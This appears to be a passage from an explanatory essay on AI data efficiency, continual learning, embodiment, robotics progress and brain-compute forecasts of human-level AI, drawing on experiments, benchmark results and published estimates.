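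### Models with a child's share

A better approach is to give a machine about as much data as a child gets and see what it learns. Researchers have done this since 2023 in a contest called BabyLM. They train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, including speech to children, conversations and children's books. One test uses pairs of sentences such as "the keys to the cupboard are lost" and "the keys to the cupboard is lost". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

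In the first year, the winning entries did better on the contest's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried presenting easy material before hard material, as parents and schools do, but this mostly didn't help. In 2024 the best entry combined two standard training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. No entry in the category that added pictures beat the organisers' own starting models. The organisers found that entries using more computing power tended to score higher, even though everyone had the same amount of text. In 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the data, since no child hears the same conversation hundreds of times. They also let models learn from a larger model's feedback, which worked well but brought in knowledge from outside the child-sized data.

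The BabyLM contests are good evidence that a general learner can acquire most of English grammar from a childhood's worth of words, without inborn rules of grammar, but much weaker evidence that it can acquire the rest of what a child knows. A 12-year-old can explain why a friend is upset or plan a trip across town, and the BabyLM models are far from being able to do either.

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong and colleagues, 2024) went further and used the experience of one real child. A boy wore a head-mounted camera for part of each week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers trained two neural networks on 61 hours of the video, about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period, and transcripts of what people said to him. One network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and the other did the same for each utterance.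 Training made the lists for a frame and an utterance more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't.

The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures from the child's world. It chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A well-known model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet got about 67 per cent. The first model had no built-in knowledge of objects and no built-in tendency to follow the speaker's gaze, though psychologists have proposed that each is necessary for learning words. But it learned only a few dozen nouns well enough to test, and most of the difficulty in learning a language comes from things other than nouns. It also received transcripts, whereas the child had to find the words in a stream of sound.

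Researchers can control an animal's experience much more tightly. In Justin Wood's laboratory, newly hatched chicks lived in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a narrow range of angles. They could later recognise it from angles they had never seen. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine. They moved a virtual camera around to collect the images a chick would have seen, and used these to train a transformer that started from random weights. They trained it only to treat images seen close together in time as similar. The transformer then solved the same recognition task as the chicks.

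The apparent difference in data efficiency on this task disappeared when the chicks and the network had the same data. The comparison wasn't perfect, because the researchers had to fit a simple labelled classifier to the network's output, while a chick walks towards the object it has adopted as a parent. Recognising one object is also much simpler than having common sense. But the result is a reason to be wary of comparing an animal's first week with a network's training on photographs from the internet, which show millions of unrelated things for an instant each.

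### What evolution could have supplied

Children can inherit only a very small summary of any pretraining by evolution, because the genome holds less than a gigabyte. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, which take up 470 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about 600 times as much. This weakens a natural reply from people who think networks are about as efficient as brains, which is that children may need little data because evolution has already done the pretraining. Zador's account of compressed wiring rules does give that reply some support.

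Timing is also a problem for the idea that evolution explains why people need so little data. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, but almost none to prepare them for algebra or computer programming. Ilya Sutskever made this point in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. Evolution could explain why people learn ancient skills efficiently, but they also learn recent ones from few examples, so he suspects they have a better way of learning than machines do.

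Evolution could still have supplied that better way of learning, along with good training signals, because a learning rule takes up much less of the genome than a body of knowledge. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes a model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) in which a baby starts with little more than a detector for one thing making another move. The thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the detector gives the baby labelled examples of hands. People tend to look towards hands, so once the baby can recognise hands and faces, it can learn to tell where someone is looking. It can then attend to whatever its mother is looking at when she says a new word.

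A programmer could write a motion detector like this in a few lines, and it would keep producing useful lessons for years. If human efficiency comes from a collection of such tricks, engineers don't need to repeat evolution's training, but they do have to identify the tricks or find others that work as well. Nobody knows how many tricks there are.

### Large brains and short lives

The brain may also learn from few examples partly because it is so large. The research that Carl Shulman cited on dividing computing power between a larger network and more text, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, recommends about 20 tokens for each parameter. If the same rule held for the brain, with one synapse for each parameter and one example a second, its 10¹⁴ synapses would need

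20 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵ examples

which would take over 60 million years. A 30-year-old has been awake for about 630 million seconds, and so has about 160,000 synapses for every second of experience. This is the calculation behind Shulman's remark to Patel that animals are "systematically way under trained".

The rate of one example a second is arbitrary, but at ten a second the total would still be six million years. The brain therefore seems to be at one extreme, with a large network and little data, and the language model at the other. Evolution could enlarge a brain but couldn't give it more time to learn without risking the animal's death. Developers had cheap text and wanted networks small enough to run for millions of customers, which partly explains why the models use so much data.

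It can't all be, at least with the usual way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for the average penalty per token, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

penalty = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first term is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. A larger network reduces the second term but not the third. With a child's 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, the third term is about 2.2. With Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, it is about 0.07. So even an infinitely large network would give the right token a typical probability of only 2 per cent after training on as much text as a child gets, compared with 17 per cent after training on as much as Qwen3 did.

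The formula describes networks trained on each piece of text only about once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times is almost as good as training on new text, but further passes soon stop helping because the network starts to memorise the text. Developers had little reason to solve this problem while new text was plentiful. That is changing because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text.

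In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto asked how well a network could do with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is not much more than a person encounters in childhood. To discourage memorising, they used weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. The best setting was about 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. Together, these changes gave the same result as about five times as much data. They kept most of the gain when they trained a single network, an eighth of the group's combined size, to copy the group.

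In early 2026 the research group Q Labs set up NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest to get the lowest penalty from 100 million tokens with no limit on computing power. Within weeks it reported doing as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens. It used a group of networks with 18 billion parameters in total, or 180 for every token. That ratio is 3,600 times what the usual rule recommends, and much closer to the brain's.

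A tenfold improvement is small compared with a factor of 270,000. But these researchers had worked on the problem only briefly and used mostly old methods. It is still unclear whether the gains would be as large for a model already trained on trillions of tokens, or whether they extend from predicting words to solving problems.

### Learning a new game

None of this measures how fast a model can learn once it has been trained. An adult starting a new job already knows English, and her employer cares how quickly she learns the job. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that models are already good at this kind of learning within a conversation. They can pick up a new notation or writing style from a handful of examples, often about as efficiently as a person.

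ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this more strictly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn through action. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) contrasts this with the foundation's first test, in which players infer a rule from finished examples and apply it without having to explore.

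*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that its games rely only on basic ideas of the kind Spelke attributes to infants. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, and a system that takes twice as many as the human baseline on a level gets only a quarter of the credit.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on games that the foundation had not published, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96 per cent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It did this by writing down the rules of each game as logical statements, in a shorthand it made up as it went along.

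The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and carries information from one step to the next. The foundation's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with that harness when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

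OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. So some of the low scores earlier in the year came from models losing their reasoning between moves. A person under the same restriction would also do badly, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the better comparison with people, though the Standard harness is still better for comparing different companies' models.

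These results are strong evidence that language models can learn some things efficiently. They are weaker evidence about how Astra compares with a person, because developers can train a model on thousands of similar games beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this had already happened with the foundation's earlier tests. A person who had practised on thousands of puzzle games would probably beat the median player too.

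Sutskever made a similar complaint in the same 2025 interview, saying that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, but more extreme. He also noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

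Astra came out ten months after Sutskever said this, and its results on new games are real evidence against his claim. But a game takes much less time to learn than a profession, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice went into those results. He is probably still right about how much training models need, though it is now much less clear that he is right about what they can learn afterwards.

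### Keeping what was learned

After a model finishes a game, it normally keeps nothing it learned. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients remember their old lives but can't form new memories. A model's context, the text it can take in at once, may hold the equivalent of a 300-page book, but reading that text doesn't change the model's weights.

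If developers simply keep training a model on each day's conversations, it tends to lose some of its older skills. The brain seems to avoid this with two systems. Transformer explains that the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in separate groups of neurons, so they don't overwrite old ones, while the neocortex changes more gradually.

The easiest substitute is to have the model keep notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes and longer contexts will provide much of the benefit during 2026 and 2027 without any breakthrough. Notes already work to some extent, but models differ in how well they judge when a note is relevant. One version of Claude ignored a stray note about apples, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing it up.

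Progress is also hard to measure because most tests use fixed questions and don't check whether a model improves with practice. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, has been designing tests that do, including some in which the facts change partway through. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* concludes that people are still better than AI at this kind of learning.

Steven Byrnes thinks notes can never be enough for a model to master a new subject. In the discussion below *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he proposes training a model on text from which every trace of linear algebra has been removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking it hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail. Ideas in linear algebra build on one another, so eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't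 understand matrices. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. If understanding the subject takes more steps than there are layers, the model will run out of layers before it finishes.

One reader objected that a model can write down what it has worked out, so that its next pass starts further along, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material, which the model has to make sense of from the beginning each time with the same unchanged weights. A student's notes help her, he argued, because her brain changed while she was writing them.

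Byrnes is right that a model can work out only so much in a single pass, but he hasn't shown that linear algebra is beyond it. A good definition can replace a long chain of reasoning with one word, for a model as well as for a student. Astra's invented shorthand is a small example, although the rules of a puzzle game are much shallower than a branch of mathematics. Nobody has run the experiment, so both sides are relying on intuition.

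Byrnes has a better explanation for why this limit rarely shows up. If a model is trained on 2 billion lines of code, a person would need a century of reading day and night to get through the same amount. Someone who had done so could complete most day-long programming tasks without learning anything new. If so, models can do a great deal of existing work without continual learning. They would need it for work that depends on ideas nobody had written down when they were trained. The reader who disagreed with Byrnes thought even AI research might require few such ideas.

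Another reader pointed to a method that Sakana AI published in February 2026. A second network reads a document and immediately produces a small change to the model's weights, so the model no longer needs the document in its context. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, because he wants a system that can keep building new knowledge on what it has already learned, as AlphaZero did over millions of games against itself. He expects someone to invent such a system eventually, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he cites the human brain as proof that one is possible.

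Scott Alexander argues that even if continual learning requires a new paradigm, it may not take long to find. His essay on Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last when we know only how long it has lasted so far. If t years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another x years is

t / (t + x)

The chance of a new breakthrough is 50 per cent within a period as long as the time since the last one, and 25 per cent within a third of that period. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25 per cent chance of something equally important within three years. Modern deep learning is about 16 years old, so there is a 25 per cent chance of a comparable advance within about five. Alexander adds that a new method could spread quickly because companies already have the computers to train it at full size.

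The same formula also gives about a 21 per cent chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 34 years. On Alexander's list of landmarks, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. He thinks another such gap is unlikely because there are far more researchers today, which is reasonable. But the formula predicts only when some major advance will arrive, and the next one might have nothing to do with continual learning.

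Several readers of Astral Codex Ten raised Byrnes's argument in the comments. One replied that it is narrower than people think, because companies no longer train models only by imitation. Another considered a model that could keep learning at work but needed 100 times as many examples as a person. It is normal for a colleague to need to be shown a task five or ten times, but the model would need to be shown it 500 to 1,000 times, and few employers would bother. The model would therefore have to both change its weights permanently and learn from a handful of examples, which current systems do only separately.

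## Is a body necessary?

Children learn by reaching for things, dropping them and falling over, as well as by listening. People who think AI needs something similar may mean that a mind cannot develop without a body, that concepts learned from text alone lack something, or that AI has to master physical skills before it counts as human-level. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Hubert Dreyfus argued mainly about development and concepts, while Steve Potter, with his robot butler, assumes that physical skill is part of the goal.

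### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the best-known experiment on whether animals must act in order to develop. They raised kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day when they put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around. The other sat in a small gondola on the opposite arm, which moved whenever the first kitten did. Both saw nearly the same things, but only the first kitten could change what it saw by walking.

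The walking kittens learned to guide their movements by sight. They stretched out their paws when lowered towards a table, blinked when an object came at them, and avoided a sheet of glass over a drop. The carried kittens did none of this reliably. But after Held and Hein let them run around a lit room for two days, they stretched out their paws and avoided the drop as normal kittens do.

So watching was not enough for the kittens to learn to control their movements by sight. The experiment provides little evidence about whether they could recognise objects or remember places, because the tests did not measure those abilities. The carried kittens also had bodies, but they lacked a connection between their own actions and what they saw next, which software can have without a body.

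### People without a limb or a sense

Some psychologists think we recognise other people's actions by simulating their movements in our brain's motor areas. If that were necessary, people born without arms should have trouble recognising actions that others do with theirs. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, showed five such people videos of an actress miming familiar actions, such as playing the guitar, and gradually revealed more of each video. All five recognised the actions as efficiently as people with arms.

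The result changes somewhat when the actions are hard to see. When the researchers reduced each action to a few moving dots at the actor's joints, three of the five participants did worse on arm movements than on leg movements, compared with other people, but two did not. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) added three more people in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, and the group as a whole was significantly less accurate on arm movements. They concluded that imitation helps when ordinary recognition fails. "Born without upper limbs" is also slightly loose, since one participant had working hands attached just below the shoulders.

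Another test asks people whether a picture shows a left or a right hand. People answer more slowly when it would be awkward to put their own hand in the pictured position, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that many researchers take this as a sign of silent imitation. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) found that people born with one hand made more errors about the hand they had never had. People who lost a hand later did not show this pattern, so having once had a hand seems to help.

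Similarly, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions efficiently, though they may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate. Having a particular body part therefore seems to help with some difficult judgements about it, but people without it can still understand most of what others do.

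People born blind can learn about colour only from what others tell them, yet they know a lot about it. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, they know that red is closer to orange than to green, and can reason about what an object's colour will cause. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age share sighted people's sense that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

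But blind people's knowledge of colour and size has gaps. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of objects whose colour has no function. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which both groups judged elephants larger than bears, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them. Blind people seem to learn from conversation what others often mention, but not the finer comparisons that sighted people can make by looking.

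None of these people lacked a body altogether, so their cases cannot show what would happen to a mind without one. Language models come closer, since they developed without bodies and can still prove theorems. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a mind needs a body to develop, at least if "mind" means the ability to do cognitive work. The models did learn from people who had bodies, but if a machine can use the results of people's physical experience, it may not need its own.

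### Concepts learned from text

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from several thousand people, to find out what the models fail to learn from recorded human knowledge. Some scales covered emotion or general qualities, such as how exciting a word is or how easy the thing it names is to imagine. Others covered how much people experience something through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body. For example, the models rated how much people experience a flower by smelling it and by moving their torso.

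The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings resembled a person's as closely as two people's ratings resembled each other. GPT-4 met this standard on all seven non-sensory scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini each met it on two to four non-sensory scales and on no sensory or movement scales.

GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, matched people better on scales related to vision than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the size of the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A correlation of 1 means that a model ranks the words in the same order as people do, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

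| Scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely tied to vision, as we would expect if training on images caused the improvement. But OpenAI disclosed little about how else the two models differed, so nobody can isolate the effect of the images. Gemini was also trained on images and still fell short on all the sensory scales. All four models are now several generations old.

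The gap may take fairly little extra training to reduce. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave a small OpenAI model extra training on people's ratings of about 2,400 words. They then compared which words the model treated as similar with people's ratings, and found that the correlation had risen from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. However, a version trained on questions and answers instead hardly improved at rating words, which suggests that some of the gain came from practice at the rating task.

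Models also differ from people in what they mention unprompted. In an experiment reported in *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts. People given this task often mention feelings, social situations and things they can sense. The models' answers differed from people's by a large and consistent margin. The researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to the senses, inner states and social life. The models therefore seem to represent some of this information without using it as people do.

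These experiments test whether a model describes concepts as people do, and a model could fail that test and still do its work well. A blind lawyer whose idea of red differs from her client's can still draft the client's contract. Such differences are more likely to matter in work that depends on physical detail, such as designing an engine so that a mechanic can reach every bolt with a spanner. Nobody has yet shown how well a model's poor ratings of movement predict its mistakes in such work.

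### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could more easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined animals' senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Our brains handle seeing and moving so well that we don't notice the work involved, but they are still bad at reasoning, so it feels harder to us even though a machine has less to match.

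If Moravec was right, AI could reach human level at cognitive work while robots are still clumsy. But the paradox may have a simpler cause. People have written down much of their reasoning, but almost nobody has recorded how their fingers move when they make a bed. If missing data is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly once companies collect it.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a different lesson from the same evolutionary history. He argued that because evolution took so long to develop sensing and movement, these must be the hard part of intelligence, and researchers should build them first. He expected reasoning and language to be fairly simple to add afterwards.

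Brooks built his robots' control systems in layers. The bottom layer connected the sensors directly to the motors so that the robot avoided obstacles. The next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places it could see. Each layer worked without waiting for the ones above it, and a higher layer could override a lower one. The robot kept no detailed internal map, because it could sense its surroundings again.

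This approach produced robots that walked over rough ground and one that collected empty drink cans from offices. A company Brooks co-founded later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. But his approach did not lead to conversation or mathematics, and language models later learned both without first learning to sense or move. He was right that physical skills are hard, but this is strong evidence against his view that engineers have to build sensing and movement first.

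### Robots in 2026

Most industrial robots still repeat fixed movements. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, assessed robots that choose their own actions. It found that robots that mainly travel from place to place, such as delivery robots and underwater inspection craft, were already in commercial use, while robots that handle objects worked reliably only on simple tasks in stable surroundings. Handling objects takes more precision, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when picking up a glass.

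The table shows some of the results they collected, along with a later test by the robotics company Figure. Most of the numbers come from the companies that made the robots.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% |
| Folding towels for commercial laundries | 99% |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% |
| Folding harder items, such as jeans | 75% |
| Difficult household challenges, such as using a key | About 52% |
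| Whole chores in homes new to the robot | 56% |

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people at these tasks. Rivière and Denain consider this a fairly small problem, because a robot can work for 20 hours a day. They think the main obstacle is that robots transfer poorly to new objects, places and tasks. No robot had come close to assembling unfamiliar flat-pack furniture or cooking a range of simple meals. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) makes the same point about homes, where the objects and their positions are always different.

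Factories can avoid much of this difficulty. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in which Figure's humanoid robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours of operation, or about 72 parts an hour. This is useful work, but BMW also installed extra barriers and partitions for safety.

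Figure's test in September 2026 is more informative about transfer. The company took a robot running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed. The robot had practised these chores elsewhere but had no training data from the 30 homes. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), reports that the evaluation was blind and that the robot finished the whole chore in 237 of 420 trials.

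The full model first learned from a large collection of human behaviour. A version that skipped this stage succeeded only 9 per cent of the time, although it had the same hardware and the same practice at the chores. Figure's *Introducing Index* explains that the company gathers this data from people through a phone app because it could not buy enough data of the right quality. The rise from 9 per cent to the full model's 56 per cent suggests that a lack of data explains a good part of Moravec's paradox.

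Figure also claims that performance improves predictably with the amount of this data, as it does in language models. If so, the company may be able to improve its robots mainly by collecting more. But Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently peer reviewed the company's figures. A trend measured on three chores may also not hold for cooking or repairs. At a 56 per cent success rate, a robot given three separate chores would finish all of them only about 18 per cent of the time.

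Other companies are selling home robots that cannot yet work alone. 1X advertises a humanoid for $20,000, but owners can book a remote human operator for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. In October, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service. Such a service shows that the company expects customers, but a published success rate would be much stronger evidence of what the robots can do.

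Some of the remaining difficulty in robotics is cognitive rather than physical, so even someone who cares only about cognitive work can't dismiss all of it. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics says that many robots have too little memory for jobs that span several rooms. A robot clearing the table has to remember where the dishwasher is after it leaves the kitchen. His team scanned more than 500 homes and collected over 10,000 hours of navigation data, roughly the time a child spends awake by the age of two and a half, then gave the robot a map that it could keep consulting.

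### Feedback without a physical body

Simulation can supply some of the experience that a body provides. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and movement trained entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 virtual environments running at once. The company varied the environments widely so that the controller would not depend on the details of any one, and the controller then worked on real robots. Simulation is less reliable for handling objects, because software has to reproduce the forces when a finger presses on cloth or a key enters a lock.

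Video contains many more situations than anyone has simulated, but a network watching it is like a kitten that is carried instead of walking. It sees what happened after someone else acted and cannot test what would have happened otherwise. Still, Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a robot that learned to walk through cluttered homes on spoken commands using only data from people, with no demonstrations by robots. This probably works because video from a moving person also shows which way the person went, so the network can learn to choose a direction from what it sees. Video doesn't record force, though, such as how hard someone grips a jar to open it.

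An AI system that uses a computer gets feedback on its own actions. It can run a program, read the error message, change one line and run it again. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in a similar way, by trying moves and seeing what changed. This feedback provides the connection between action and result that the carried kittens lacked, and for work done on a computer, it comes from the same environment as the work itself. Some results, such as those of managing people, take months to appear, but a body would not shorten that wait.

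### If only cognitive work counts

The definition of human-level AI used here doesn't require physical skills, such as the ability to make a bed. The claim about physical skill therefore doesn't apply, but the goal is also less impressive. A system that met the definition could advise a nurse or an electrician but couldn't replace them, because their jobs combine cognitive and physical work. It could design a chemistry experiment but would need a person or a robot to carry it out, which might limit how fast it could make discoveries.

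The remaining worry is mostly that text leaves out much of what people learn by handling things, and images supply only part of it. This missing knowledge could cause errors in engineering, medicine and other desk work about physical things, but developers can look for those errors and collect data to correct them. The evidence from blind people suggests that someone can lack a whole sense and still do most cognitive work well.

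The studies of limbs and eyes don't answer the whole objection, because a body also gives people hunger, pain and fear. Dreyfus thought that such needs make some things matter more than others. If Byrnes is right that inborn drives direct much of human learning, a machine may need something that does the same job. The machine would not have to feel hungry, since developers can reward a program for whatever they choose. But they would still have to find out which rewards produce good judgement.

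## From the argument to a date

Forecasters turn the argument into a date by estimating how much computation a human brain does while growing up, and when developers will be able to use that much to train a machine. If people are capable mainly because they have large learned networks, and machines learn about as efficiently as brains do, a machine trained with roughly that much computation should reach human level.

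### A lifetime of computing

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Most forecasters take their figure for the brain from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). His main method estimates how many operations a computer would need to imitate the brain's mechanisms. For example, if 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on about one signal a second, and imitating each signal takes 10 operations, the computer needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

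Carlsmith found values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so his central estimate gives

10¹⁵ FLOP a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

for a brain's first 30 years. His plausible range gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶.

Carlsmith concluded that even if his best guesses about the brain's computing power were right, AI as capable as the brain might not come soon. In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so ten of them already matched his central estimate for the brain. But a computer also needs enough memory and the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

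### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around his estimate in a 2020 draft report. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one with effects as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. The brain's lifetime total was one of several "biological anchors" she used to estimate how much computing the training would take.

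She adjusted the lifetime total upwards twice. As Steven Byrnes explains in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), she first multiplied it by a range centred on 1,000, partly because human inventions usually take far more energy to make or run than their natural counterparts, and partly because many AI models needed more data than a person takes in. That raised the central figure to 10²⁷ FLOP. She then ruled out the lowest values, because 10²⁴ FLOP cost only about $10 million in 2019 and the companies that could easily afford it had not produced transformative AI. According to Epoch AI, her final median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave it a weight of only 5 per cent.

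| Anchor | What it assumes a machine needs | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does while growing up, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback over years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
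| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10 per cent of her probability for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The effect is clear at once in a network that predicts the next word, but it might take years to show in one that runs a company. Cotra considered the length of the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

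She combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms, and estimated a chance of about 8 per cent that developers would train transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She put most of the weight on scenarios in which networks must learn as inefficiently as those of 2020 did, so her median of 2050 depends much less on the lifetime total than people sometimes suppose.

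### Cannell's rule

In 2022 Jacob Cannell turned his own version of the argument into a much simpler forecast. He proposed that the capability of a good learning system is roughly proportional to the computing it has done during its training or its lifetime:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations at each step and T is the number of steps. He estimated P for several brains and artificial networks and found that ordering them by P matched his ranking of their abilities. His estimates were 10¹¹ operations for a roundworm, 10¹⁷ for a honey bee, 2 × 10²² for a raven, 3 × 10²³ for the language model GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a person. His human figure is ten times the one based on Carlsmith's central estimate, because he thought current networks would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP a second to match a brain.

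Cannell expected AI to become roughly as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at about 75 per cent. He accepted that this might take new algorithms as well as larger networks. But he thought hardware was what held researchers back, since they have plenty of ideas and each is expensive to test at full size.

The rule fits the animals fairly well, but placing networks among them takes a lot of judgement. Cannell put a program that plays the video game Minecraft somewhere between a cat and a raven, and other people might rank it very differently. His list also included the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They had done the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 5,000 times his figure for a person, without learning anything. He meant the rule to apply only to systems that learn efficiently, and people disagree about whether today's networks do.

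### Machines that have passed the total

Developers have already trained models with much more computation than a brain does in a lifetime. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative reported in September 2025 that the largest published estimate for any model was about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4. That is 500 times Carlsmith's central figure for a lifetime and 50 times Cannell's. Even if the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, the Grok 4 estimate is five times the lifetime total.

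Yet Grok 4 was not a human-level AI by the definition used here. GPT-5, which came out within weeks of it, scored 57 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Several explanations are possible, and more than one could be right.

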